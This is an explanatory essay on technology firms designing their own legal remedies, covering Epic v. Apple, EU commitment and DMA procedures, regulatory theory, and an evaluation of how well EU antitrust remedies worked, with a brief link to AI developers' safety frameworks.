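# When technology firms design their own compliance: the record in competition and privacy law, and what it suggests for AI safety frameworks

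## What does it mean for a firm to design its own compliance?

When regulators or courts require a technology firm to change its conduct, they often specify the result and let the firm choose the method. Lawyers call the required change a remedy. A remedy is self-designed when the firm that must follow it also drafts its details. Browser choice screens, cookie banners and the rules for links in app stores have all come about this way.

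Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple over the rules of the App Store, where iPhone owners get their apps. In September 2021 a federal court in California ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that send customers to other ways of paying. Apple then wrote the rules for those links. It limited how they could look and where they could appear, and it charged a 27% commission on the purchases that followed, compared with 30% for purchases inside the app. The court held Apple in contempt in April 2025. An appeals court upheld that finding in December, though it thought the lower court's ban on any commission went too far. Apple (2026) reprinted the opinion with its petition asking the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

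### Duty, mechanism and proof

The dispute mixed together three things that are worth separating. The duty is what the firm must achieve, which here is to let developers point customers to another way of paying. The mechanism is how the firm does this, here through the wording it permits for a link, the link's place on the page, and the commission. The proof is whatever lets an outsider know that the mechanism meets the duty.

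Apple first tried to prove its compliance with a notice to the court that summarised its changes. To check the notice, the court held nine days of hearings, which began in May 2024 and resumed in February 2025, and ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents. Unlike the notice, this evidence showed that Apple had believed its three-point discount was too small to attract many developers, because handling payments themselves would cost them more than the discount saved.

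When a regulator lets a firm "design its own compliance", the firm usually designs the mechanism for meeting a duty. Sometimes it also writes a good part of the duty, and often it supplies most of the proof that it has complied. It helps to ask which of these the firm controls, because a firm can accept a duty without complaint, build a mechanism that defeats it, and then present a description of the mechanism as if it were proof of compliance.

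### From a promise to a specification

The law has several ways of dividing this work, and they run roughly from most freedom for the firm to least.

In the loosest arrangement, a firm makes a voluntary promise and writes all the terms itself. Frontier safety frameworks began this way. In these documents, an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. New laws require some developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes the promise a legal duty, but the developer still writes much of it.

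When an industry adopts a standard, a committee writes the rules for compliance instead of a single firm. For example, a battery maker in the EU can show that its product meets the law by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The maker gives up some freedom, though its own engineers may well sit on the committee. Setting a standard takes six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

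In a commitment decision, a single firm again drafts the terms, but they become legally binding. IBM offered to supply spare parts and technical information, on reasonable terms, to independent companies that maintained its mainframe computers. The Commission, which also enforces EU competition law, made the offer binding and closed the case without finding a breach. The European Union describes the case in *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), a paper on the Commission's practice written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

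A legislature can also impose a duty and leave the method open. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, does this for gatekeepers, firms the Commission has designated as controlling an important route between businesses and users. One duty is interoperability, which requires Apple to let other companies' products work with the iPhone's operating system. Apple chose a process in which developers submit requests. According to *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, by Feasey, Monti and de Streel, the Commission would have preferred interoperability by design, which would have saved developers time and money, but it accepted Apple's approach and began improving it.

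The next type is an order that follows a finding against the firm and that the firm must interpret, like the one Apple received in California. The EU counterpart is a prohibition decision, which finds a breach and orders the firm to end it. In 2017, the Commission ruled that Google had unlawfully favoured its own shopping service and ordered it to stop. The decision left the method to Google, stating that "it is for Google and Alphabet to choose between those various ways" (quoted in van den Boom and Podszun, 2025, *Procedures in the DMA*). The Commission's 2018 decision on Google's Android phone software also let Google choose how to comply. The Commission set a deadline for Google to report its plans, and Google's measures included a choice screen, which asks users to pick a search engine instead of giving them a preset one.

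U.S. courts have not settled how freely a firm may read such an order. The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June to decide whether a court can hold a firm in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text does not address the conduct in question (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Apple argues that it lacked fair warning because the 2021 order did not mention commissions. The appeals court had answered that to "prohibit" can also mean to hinder severely, and that reading orders too literally would leave judges closing one loophole after another. Epic's lawyers likewise wrote, in a brief described in Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reported on 26 November that a coalition of states had taken Epic's side, as had Spotify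 and Microsoft. If Apple wins, judges who want to control how a firm complies will have to specify much more in the original order.

At the strict end, the regulator writes the compliance mechanism itself. Under the DMA, the Commission does this through specification decisions. It issued two to Apple in March 2025, and even set a deadline of 1 June 2026 by which a notifications feature for other companies' devices had to work.

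The ranking is only rough. Apple gave itself more room under a court order than IBM had under a commitment it wrote itself. But few cases fall at the strict end, at least in EU competition law. By the European Union's count, the Commission adopted 25 decisions on abuse of a dominant position between 2012 and late 2022. Twelve were commitment decisions, in which the firm offered the terms. Of the 13 prohibition decisions, only two, against the Austrian recycling company ARA and the brewer AB InBev, contained instructions beyond an order to stop. In the other 11, the firm had to work out for itself what stopping involved.

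### How a commitment case runs

The procedure comes from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*, under which the European Commission and national authorities apply EU competition law. Article 9 covers commitments.

A case starts with a preliminary assessment, in which the Commission tells the firm its concerns. By then, the Commission must already intend to order the firm to stop the conduct. If it also intends to impose a fine, a commitment decision is not appropriate, so cartels generally do not qualify.

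The firm then offers commitments. It has no formal deadline and can make an offer even after the Commission has issued a statement of objections, the formal list of charges. The Commission may refuse. If it is inclined to accept, it holds a market test, in which it publishes the proposed commitments with a summary of the case and gives rivals, customers and other interested parties at least a month to comment. The Commission does not market-test remedies it imposes in a prohibition decision, so outsiders can get a better look at a draft written by the firm than at one written by the regulator.

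The firm receives the comments and can revise its text. Under the *Alrosa* judgment of 2010, the Commission need only verify that the final commitments address its concerns and that the firm has not offered less burdensome commitments that would address them equally well. It does not have to search for the least burdensome remedy, as it would in a prohibition decision. A firm can therefore end up bound to more than the Commission could have ordered.

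The Commission consults a committee of national competition authorities before deciding. It then makes the commitments binding, often for a fixed period, and declares that there are no longer grounds for action. It does not find a breach, which is a real loss for companies that hoped to rely on such a finding when suing for damages. In most cases the Commission also has the firm appoint a monitoring trustee, an independent person or company that checks whether the firm is carrying out the commitments and reports to the Commission.

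If the firm breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the firm complies. The Commission does not have to prove that the original conduct was unlawful, only that the firm broke its commitments. By late 2022 it had imposed such a fine once, on Microsoft in 2013.

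These rules may change. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, and the member states would agree on it in 2027 at the earliest.

### How the DMA cycle runs

The DMA's duties apply even if nobody suspects the firm of wrongdoing. The Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper for particular services, and the firm then has six months to comply with the whole list of duties. For most of the first group of gatekeepers, that period ended in early March 2024. Feasey and colleagues counted seven gatekeepers, with 23 services between them.

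Article 8(1) of the DMA requires the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance. The duty to demonstrate it is unusual. In ordinary EU competition cases, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it, under Article 2 of the 2003 regulation. The DMA lets the gatekeeper design how it will comply, but also makes it responsible for proving that it has complied.

The firm provides that proof mainly through its compliance report under Article 11, which it updates every year and publishes in a version without business secrets. Rivals and business customers can read the report and tell the Commission where they think the measures fall short. A good deal of informal negotiation, which the DMA hardly mentions, also goes on around the report.

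If the Commission remains unconvinced, it can open a formal investigation under Article 20, with powers to demand information, interview people and inspect premises. It should aim to finish within 12 months. The case against Meta over its use of personal data opened on 25 March 2024 and ended in a finding of non-compliance on 23 April 2025, about a month over that target. When the Commission makes such a finding, it orders the firm to stop and sometimes fines it. The gatekeeper must then explain how it intends to comply, so it is again designing its own compliance. The April 2025 decisions against Meta and Apple described only in general terms what the Commission expected.

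Lawyers disagree about what the Commission should do when a gatekeeper changes its conduct during an investigation. An ordinary DMA case has no equivalent of the commitment decision, so the Commission cannot make the new conduct binding, and the firm might later reverse it. Van den Boom and Podszun therefore insist on a formal finding about the original conduct. Feasey and colleagues think the Commission can close the case once the firm complies, and point out that it did so after Apple altered its measures under Article 6(3).

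The duty to demonstrate compliance has so far been less demanding in practice than its wording suggests. Feasey and colleagues interviewed 21 organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 companies that depend on gatekeepers' services. The sample is small, but the general view was that the first reports were disappointing. Some interviewees said that most of the public versions did not meet the Commission's template and that this had had no consequences. A poor report may not be enough for a non-compliance decision, since the Commission has to show a breach of one of the underlying duties. The gatekeepers complained that the Commission would not tell them clearly enough what it would accept.

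### Doing what the remedy says, and achieving what it was for

A remedy is implemented if the firm does what it requires, and effective if it achieves its purpose. The Commission fined Microsoft in 2013 over implementation, because the company had promised to show Windows users a screen on which they could choose a browser and had not fully done so. If Microsoft had shown the screen to every user, and every user had picked Microsoft's browser anyway, implementation would have been perfect but the browser market would have looked the same as before. The Commission could not have fined Microsoft, because the company would have kept its promise. It could not easily have reopened the case either. The regulation allows a case to be reopened when the facts have materially changed, when the firm has broken its commitments, or when it supplied incomplete or misleading information. None of these grounds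 plainly covers a commitment that the firm honours but that does not work.

Whether the imagined screen failed is debatable. According to the European Union's paper, an effective remedy creates "new realistic commercial opportunities", and it is up to other companies to seize them; the Commission cannot guarantee a particular market outcome. On that view, a screen that gave rival browsers a fair chance could count as effective even if few people chose them. But it is hard to tell whether few people chose rivals because they didn't want them or because the screen's design subtly discouraged them.

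The DMA requires gatekeepers to demonstrate effective compliance, but its internal checks do not yet fully reflect that duty. Each gatekeeper must appoint a compliance officer, and the Commission's template requires confirmation that the report is factually accurate, which concerns implementation rather than effectiveness. Feasey and colleagues suggest that the officer could also be required to give an opinion, as a financial auditor does, on whether the measures in the report amount to compliance.

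## Why do regulators let firms write the remedy?

Regulators keep accepting remedies written by the firms that must follow them, even though a firm can comply to the letter and still defeat the remedy's purpose. They do so mainly because the firm knows much more than they do about its own products and systems.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) made the case for letting firms write their own rules, after a research programme of interviews with more than 200 senior executives at large companies, many of them drug makers. At one American company's Australian subsidiary, head office sent a team of inspectors, normally three, twice a year. They arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also do things that officials had no legal power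 to do. One quality manager secretly put understrength product into the samples to find out whether the laboratory staff would report it.

But a company that is better able to police itself is "not necessarily more willing". Braithwaite thought voluntary schemes would stop violations that cost the company money, or that it could end for free, but would miss most of the others. His proposal was meant to keep the benefit of the firm's knowledge and give the firm a motive to use it.

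### Private rules with public force

Under enforced self-regulation, the government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. Citizens' groups and other outsiders could comment on the draft, and an agency would approve it or send it back if it was too lax. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. The company would have to pay for an internal compliance group. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. Government inspectors would mostly check the compliance group and occasionally spot-check the business.

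Braithwaite expected the rules a company writes for itself to be more precise than general laws. Many countries require companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so vague that a defendant can usually find an expert to defend its bookkeeping. A single detailed accounting law covering every business would suit hardly any of them. A company's own rules could be short and exact, which would make breaches easier to prove.

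Rules that firms write for themselves could also change faster. If researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a general rule may take years because each industry raises its own objections. If every company instead had to write its own rule at once, the willing ones would be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. People also tend to carry out decisions better when they helped make them.

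Parts of the scheme already existed in American coal mining, where operators wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and controlling dust, and a federal agency approved them. Officials approved most plans in a couple of working days, though an unusual one could take thirty. The plans were legally enforceable. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan.

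Braithwaite attached conditions. The company must be large enough to support a compliance group with some independence, whose head reports to the chief executive and not to production or sales managers. The legislature must set minimum standards that no private rule can undercut. Some limits, such as the amount of dust in a mine's air, should be national and non-negotiable.

An EU commitment decision comes fairly close to this model because it includes a market test and fines for broken commitments. The orders against Apple in California and Google in 2017 had no approval stage, and the DMA does not require gatekeepers to get approval before they put their designs into use. In those cases the firm's design takes effect before any dispute over it.

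### A threat in reserve

A decade later, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) treated enforced self-regulation as one level in a pyramid of interventions. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and self-regulation, moves up to more intrusive measures if the firm performs badly, and comes back down if it improves. Enforced self-regulation sits in the middle, between trusting the firm and dictating its conduct. The approach borrows from tit-for-tat, a strategy in game theory that reciprocates cooperation and punishes betrayal, but then forgives.

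The tougher a regulator's strongest measures are, the less often it should need them. This only works if the firm believes that the regulator will escalate to them. The DMA's strongest measures are tough on paper. Fines can reach 20% of global turnover, and the Commission can even break up a gatekeeper, as Carugati (2023) notes in *Compliance principles for the Digital Markets Act*. A firm that doubts the Commission would use these measures has less reason to cooperate when the Commission uses milder ones.

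Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator on friendly terms with an industry may start to serve it. They proposed giving citizens' groups a formal part in the process, so that the regulator and the firm never deal with each other alone. They did not think any one arrangement was best everywhere, and they wanted delegation to firms to be "neither wholesale nor unconditional".

### When the regulator cannot write the rule itself

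*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes when regulators should delegate to firms. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can tell them what equipment or methods to use. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a required result and let firms choose the method. If neither condition holds, it can require firms to analyse their own risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it.

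Food safety is a clear example of why regulators let firms design their own controls. Inspectors cannot see or smell most dangerous microbes, and some meat has to leave the plant before laboratory results come back. Processing methods also vary too much for one set of rules to suit every plant. So American regulators require each processor to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record what happens there.

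Of the two conditions, large technology platforms certainly meet the one on variety. Carugati lists the first 22 services that the Commission designated under the DMA, which range from search engines and messaging services to operating systems. Opening an operating system to outsiders also creates security risks, which its maker is likely to understand best. As for results, the DMA obliges Apple to give iPhone owners a choice of app stores, and whether they really have that choice is harder to measure than how many use a rival store. Carugati points out that the DMA does not oblige Apple to reach any particular number of such users. The argument for delegation looks weaker for a screen that asks people to pick a browser, which a regulator could probably specify in a few pages.

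Coglianese and Lazer also modelled the firm's incentives. Planning costs money, and acting on the plan may save money or cost more. If a firm would profit from acting on a plan but would not bother to make one, the government only needs to require the planning. For example, a Massachusetts law required firms to study how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but did not require them to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many paid for themselves.

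If acting on the plan costs the firm more than it gains, the government has to enforce both the planning and the action. Coglianese and Lazer thought this was probably the most common situation. They pointed out that a firm that expects to have to carry out whatever its plan recommends has a reason to avoid looking for expensive solutions, or to hide any it finds. Most competition remedies cost the firm more than it gains. An effective choice screen or app store link sends customers to other companies, so the firm has little reason to look for a better one.

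The food safety record was mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line it had come to inspect was not running. Three years into the programme, most processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always including an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet after the rules took effect, the rate of *Salmonella* in meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes.

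Pollution planning offers a better test, because 14 American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and others did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those subject to the rules had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. This is good evidence that requiring a firm to plan can change what it does, even if the rules don't say what the plan must achieve, although the release figures came from the plants' own reports.

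In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged the gains from planning rules unlikely to be large or dependable enough to make such rules the mainstay of environmental protection. Platforms call for further caution, because a factory that wastes less solvent may save money, whereas a platform that makes it easier for users to leave usually loses money.

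### Compliance on paper

Braithwaite knew that firms might write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. Company lawyers would go over a draft far more carefully than any official could, and would get provisions past the agency before it understood them. Braithwaite admitted there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, but suspected that a complicated general law would be at least as easy to evade.

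Later critics worried about a less deliberate problem, that compliance procedures were being accepted without proof that they worked. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman set out at length her argument about how American employers responded to civil rights law. Employers created anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which could look like compliance whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges then came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that the law rewards companies for having internal compliance programmes without good evidence that the programmes prevent misconduct. Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False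 Promise* (2020), arguing that policies, assessments and paper trails were replacing actual protection of people's data.

A regulator could try to look beyond a firm's compliance paperwork by reading its internal reports, but employees may then start writing those reports with the regulator in mind. American drug companies raised this objection when the Food and Drug Administration required their laboratories to set up internal quality units. The agency agreed that its inspectors would not routinely ask for the units' findings. Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which the reports stay private only as long as management follows their advice.

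*Has the Commission kicked its addiction to commitments decisions?* (Costesec, 2016) shows why commitment decisions appeal to both sides. The firm avoids a fine and a finding that claimants could use against it. The Commission gets a lower burden of proof and a wider choice of remedies. But these decisions have drawbacks even when the commitments are sound. Because a decision only identifies "concerns", it sets no precedent, and other firms learn little about what the law forbids. Courts rarely get the chance to clarify the law, since only three commitment decisions appeared to have faced a legal challenge by mid-2016. The procedure also had not saved much time on average.

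Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told the Financial Times in 2015 that it was "very important not to make a habit out of settlement". Settlement was arguably already a habit by then. *Ten Years of Commitment Decisions Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003* (Wils, 2015) reports that commitment decisions made up more than half of the Commission's formal antitrust decisions, excluding cartel cases, in the ten years after the procedure began. The missing precedent probably matters most for new kinds of conduct, where nobody yet knows what the law allows. If the law is already clear, regulators lose much less by accepting a quick and binding fix.

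### What a weak design costs the firm

A small model with invented figures shows why a firm might choose a design it expects the regulator to reject.

Suppose that full compliance would cost a firm all of a certain stream of revenue, worth R a year. The firm chooses how effective its design will be, on a scale e from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full compliance), and loses that share of the revenue. After T years the regulator rules on the design. There is a probability p that it rejects a weak one and imposes a fine F. Up to the ruling, the firm can expect these costs:

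- Weak design: e × R × T + p × F
- Full compliance: R × T

Suppose full compliance would cost a firm 1,000 million a year (R), a ruling takes three years (T), and the firm then has a 70% chance (p) of a 500 million fine (F). A design that gives up only a fifth of the money (e = 0.2) costs the firm 600 million before the ruling and an expected 350 million in fines, or 950 million in total, compared with 3,000 million for full compliance. The two would cost the same if the fine were (1 − e) × R × T ÷ p, or about 3,430 million, which is nearly seven times the fine assumed here.

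| What changes | Weak design (millions) | Full compliance (millions) | Fine that makes them equal (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 3,000 | 3,430 |
| Ruling after one year | 550 | 1,000 | 1,140 |
| Rejection is certain | 1,100 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Chance of rejection falls to 35% | 775 | 3,000 | 6,860 |
| Fine rises to 4,000 million | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,430 |

Better detection does little to deter the firm here. Even if the regulator is certain to reject the design, the firm saves 1,900 million by submitting it, because the fine is so small compared with three years of revenue. A faster ruling has more effect. With the original fine and 70% chance of rejection, full compliance becomes cheaper if the ruling comes within about five months.

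Regulators can rarely work that fast, but they can make the fine grow with the delay. If the fine were more than about 1,140 million for each year the weak design was in use, the firm would gain nothing by prolonging the case.

The model also suggests why a firm would offer a partial design instead of refusing to comply. The regulator would probably punish an outright refusal in less than three years. If it didn't, refusing would be the cheapest option. Suppose the regulator rejects an empty design after six months. The firm then pays the 500 million fine and loses 2,500 million by complying for the rest of the three years. The total is 3,000 million, the same as if it had complied from the start. A design that works a little and takes time to assess is worth much more to the firm.

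This calculation leaves out part of the firm's incentive to propose a weak design. If the regulator accepts the design, which has a 30% chance in the example, the firm keeps saving 800 million a year after the ruling. If the regulator rejects it, the firm may get to propose another, which would repeat some of the delay.

The model also leaves out damage to reputation, lawsuits and the cost of fighting the case. These make breaking the rules less attractive, and can cost a firm more than it gains. Braithwaite gives the example of Allied Chemical, which made about $600,000 a year from a chemical called Kepone. After unlawfully discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia, the company paid almost $30 million in fines, settlements, legal fees and voluntary restitution.

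The model also treats the case as a single encounter, while a large platform will face the same regulator for decades. Ayres and Braithwaite's strategy depends on repeated encounters, because a firm that cheats now can expect harsher treatment later. If the harsher treatment never comes, the firm could instead learn that delay benefits it.

Not every weak design is calculated, either. Gatekeepers complain that they cannot tell what the Commission will accept, and the complaint has some basis, since Carugati found that the DMA does not fully explain what counts as compliance.

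People within a firm can disagree about compliance. Braithwaite saw drug companies whose compliance staff often won arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety, partly because the staff's careers depended on finding problems. Some engineers and lawyers at technology firms surely want to comply too, but they may find it harder to win the argument, because an app store link that nobody uses mostly hurts the firm's competitors, while a bad batch of medicine hurts the drug company's own customers and can ruin its reputation.

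## How often have firms' commitments worked?

A firm that loses money by complying has good reason to offer a weak remedy. How often firms do so is hard to measure. The best attempt so far is the European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed two decades of EU competition decisions and studied twelve cases closely. Firms fully carried out most of the remedies in those twelve cases, but fewer than half of the remedies fully achieved their purpose.

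The European Commission paid for the first systematic evaluation of EU antitrust remedies, which a group led by the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA carried out. Two members of the group, Nicola Tosini and Peter Whelan, described the results in *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog.

### Choosing the cases

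The evaluators began with all 108 non-cartel decisions that the Commission adopted between 24 January 2003 and the end of 2022. Of these, 57 were prohibition decisions and 51 were commitment decisions.

About 80% of the prohibition decisions only ordered the firm to stop. Over time, the Commission began to word these orders more broadly, to also forbid "any act or conduct having the same or equivalent object or effect". The evaluators found just 12 decisions that also imposed a remedy. They counted more broadly than the European Union's OECD paper, which recognised only the ARA and AB InBev decisions among abuse cases since 2012. For example, they included the decision that required Motorola to remove clauses from its patent licences.

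Every commitment decision contains a remedy. *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025) reports 38 purely behavioural remedies, six structural ones, and seven behavioural ones with a structural element, such as handing over airport slots. All six structural remedies concerned energy markets.

The evaluators then excluded decisions that only ordered firms to stop their conduct, decisions that courts had annulled at least in part, and decisions still under appeal. This left seven prohibition decisions, of which they studied five, and 49 commitment decisions, which they ranked by importance. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) reports that the ranking used measures such as the length of the decision, how often it was downloaded, and how much of the press release dealt with the remedy. The evaluators took seven commitment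 decisions from the top of the ranking, making sure to cover different industries, years and types of remedy.

The sample therefore includes most of the eligible imposed remedies but only one in seven of the offered ones, and those are among the most prominent. It also misses much of what matters for large platforms. The final twelve cases exclude three decisions against Google that were still under appeal, over its shopping results, Android and search advertising, as well as Microsoft's commitment to show a browser choice screen. The only case about the design of a software platform is one against Microsoft from 2004.

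### The ratings

The evaluators rated each remedy's implementation and effectiveness separately. They judged effectiveness against the objective the Commission had set in that decision. If the objective was only to end the conduct, full compliance automatically made the remedy effective. A remedy meant to change a market had to do more to be rated effective, so two remedies with "full" ratings can have achieved quite different things.

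The evidence came from documents and 60 oral or written interviews with the Commission's case teams, the firms, monitoring trustees and other companies in the market. Nearly all the interviewees had a stake in the answer. Officials had designed or accepted the remedies, the firms wanted credit for complying, and their competitors may have wanted tougher action. The evaluators tried to balance these accounts. Some evaluators had also advised companies in the cases, so NERA and the trustee Thomas Hoehn did not evaluate the Microsoft case, and Hoehn did not evaluate the Mastercard case either.

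They did not estimate what would have happened in each market without the remedy. Arenas explains that a more rigorous quantitative analysis would have limited them to far fewer cases.

The Microsoft decision contained two separate remedies, so the twelve cases produced 13 pairs of ratings. Here they are in order of date:

| Case | Year | Origin | What the firm had to do | Implementation | Effectiveness |
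|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (bundling) | 2004 | Imposed | Offer Windows without its media player | Full | None |
| Microsoft (technical information) | 2004 | Imposed | Give rivals information they needed to work with its products | Partial | Partial |
| Mastercard | 2007 | Imposed | Limit the fees banks charge each other on card payments | None | None |
| Rambus (memory chip patents) | 2009 | Offered | Cap its royalties | Full | Partial |
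| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia | 2010 | Offered | Release airport slots | Partial | Partial |
| ENI (energy) | 2010 | Offered | Sell assets | Full | Partial |
| E-books | 2012 | Offered | Change contracts | Full | Partial |
| Deutsche Bahn (railways) | 2013 | Offered | Give access to infrastructure and separate some operations | Full | Full |
| Motorola (phone patents) | 2014 | Imposed | Remove contract clauses | Full | Full |
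| ARA (recycling) | 2016 | Imposed | Sell part of its business or assets | Full | Full |
| AB InBev (beer) | 2019 | Imposed | Use labels in several languages | Full | Full |
| Broadcom (chips) | 2020 | Offered | Remove contract clauses | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Aspen (medicines) | 2021 | Offered | Cap prices | Full | Full |

The evaluators could not reach a conclusion on Broadcom. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the fix?* (2025) reports that there was no monitoring trustee and that the main companies in the market refused to comment. Firms fully implemented nine of the other 12 remedies, or three quarters, and five of the 12 were fully effective. MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings, calls for bolder approach* (2025) put the share not fully implemented at one third, presumably because it included Broadcom.

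A success rate of five in 12 is low, but not drastically lower than that of other remedies. Kar and colleagues note that when the Commission last reviewed the conditions it attaches to mergers, in 2005, it judged 57% of them effective.

In four cases the firm did everything the decision required, but the remedy still fell short. Tosini and Whelan suggest that the remedy's design did not always suit its objective. Timing also mattered in the case of Rambus, which the Commission suspected of misleading an industry body into adopting a standard that relied on Rambus's patents, and then charging too much to use them. By the time Rambus capped its royalties, the market had adjusted to its pricing, and prices fell less than expected.

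### Behavioural remedies and older cases

The evaluators concluded that purely behavioural remedies did worst. Of the eight they could rate, three were fully effective, compared with two of the four remedies that had a structural element. The two remedies that had no effect were both behavioural. The conclusion makes sense, because someone has to keep monitoring a firm's behaviour, whereas a firm sells a business only once.

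But the numbers are tiny. Firms fully implemented six of those eight behavioural remedies and three of the other four, or 75% in each case. Behavioural remedies have a lower implementation rate only if Broadcom counts as a failure. The two purely structural remedies were the sales by ARA and ENI, and ENI's was only partly effective.

The date of the decision makes a much bigger difference. None of the six oldest remedies was fully effective, and firms fully implemented only three of them. Firms fully implemented the six newest remedies that the evaluators could rate, and five of those were fully effective. If the five successes had been spread at random across the twelve remedies, all five would have fallen in the same half only about 1.5% of the time.

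The evaluators think the Commission got better at designing remedies, which is plausible, but some of the later remedies were also simpler. Printing a label in several languages is easier to specify and check than giving competitors usable technical information. The evaluators also left out cases under appeal, so some of the most contested recent decisions are missing.

### Did firms comply better with their own proposals?

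The evaluators found that imposed remedies had more implementation problems, and more serious ones, than remedies firms offered themselves. We would expect the opposite if firms wrote remedies mainly to evade them.

The difference between offered and imposed remedies is small. Firms fully implemented five of the six offered remedies that the evaluators could rate, and four of the six imposed ones. Two of the offered remedies were fully effective, compared with three of the imposed ones. Because the totals are odd, with nine full implementations and five full successes, the two groups had to differ by at least one on each measure.

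The imposed and offered remedies differ more in how badly they went wrong. Mastercard did not implement the remedy imposed on it, and two imposed remedies had no effect. All six offered remedies that received a rating worked at least partly, though four of them worked only partly.

Compliance may be better in commitment cases partly because easier cases settle. A commitment decision needs the agreement of both the firm and the Commission, so the most bitter disputes probably end in prohibition decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms fully implement 90% of remedies in easy cases and 50% in hard ones, no matter who drafted them. If 80% of commitment cases are easy but only 20% of prohibition cases are, firms will fully implement 82% of offered remedies and 58% of imposed ones. Firms would appear to comply better with remedies they wrote themselves, even though the gap came entirely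 from the mix of cases.

The ratings cannot rule this out, because they do not separately measure how hard each case was. The selection may also have had the opposite effect, because the seven commitment decisions were among the more prominent on a long list, and prominent cases may well be harder than average.

Another possibility is that firms offer remedies that cost them little. They would then tend to keep their promises, but the promises would not achieve much. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. Firms fully implemented five remedies they had offered and four that were imposed on them. Three of the five offered remedies were only partly effective, compared with one of the four imposed ones.

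The same pattern also has an explanation that is more flattering to firms. A firm can commit to more than the Commission could have ordered, so the remedies firms offer may have more ambitious objectives, which are harder to achieve in full. ENI's promise to sell assets does not look like a token offer. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each remedy cost the firm.

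Market tests may also help, since competitors can find flaws in a draft. But only commitments have to go through these tests, so it is impossible to separate their benefit from the effects of other differences between the two kinds of decision.

The effect of monitoring trustees would be easier to test, because only about half of the purely behavioural commitments had one. Researchers could compare the two groups, but they would need many more ratings than this evaluation provides. Trustees are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Microsoft had one after the 2004 decision and still gave its competitors incomplete information. The Commission has not appointed one in a prohibition case since then, yet Motorola, ARA and AB InBev all complied fully.

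The ratings allow a partial test of only one explanation, the age of the remedies. Both imposed remedies with implementation problems date from 2007 or earlier, and firms fully implemented every rated remedy from 2012 onwards, whether imposed or offered. The evaluation therefore gives little reason to think that firms comply better because they wrote the terms, though it is evidence against the idea that they routinely ignore their own commitments.

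The line between offered and imposed remedies is also blurry. The Commission formally imposed ARA's remedy, but only after a procedure in which the company cooperated. Microsoft was uncooperative, yet it still had considerable control over its imposed remedy because only Microsoft could write the technical documents its competitors needed. According to *Fixing the fix?*, the first versions were unusable, and meaningful compliance took years of legal battles.

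### Faster cases and better orders

Commitments have a clearer advantage in speed. Prohibition proceedings took about 45 months on average and commitment proceedings about 26. Costesec had found little time saved by 2016, so the gap may have widened since, or the two counts may have used different methods. Settling does not necessarily save the Commission 19 months, because the cases that settle tend to be simpler and would probably have finished sooner anyway. The averages also exclude time spent after the decision, such as the years of argument over Microsoft's documents.

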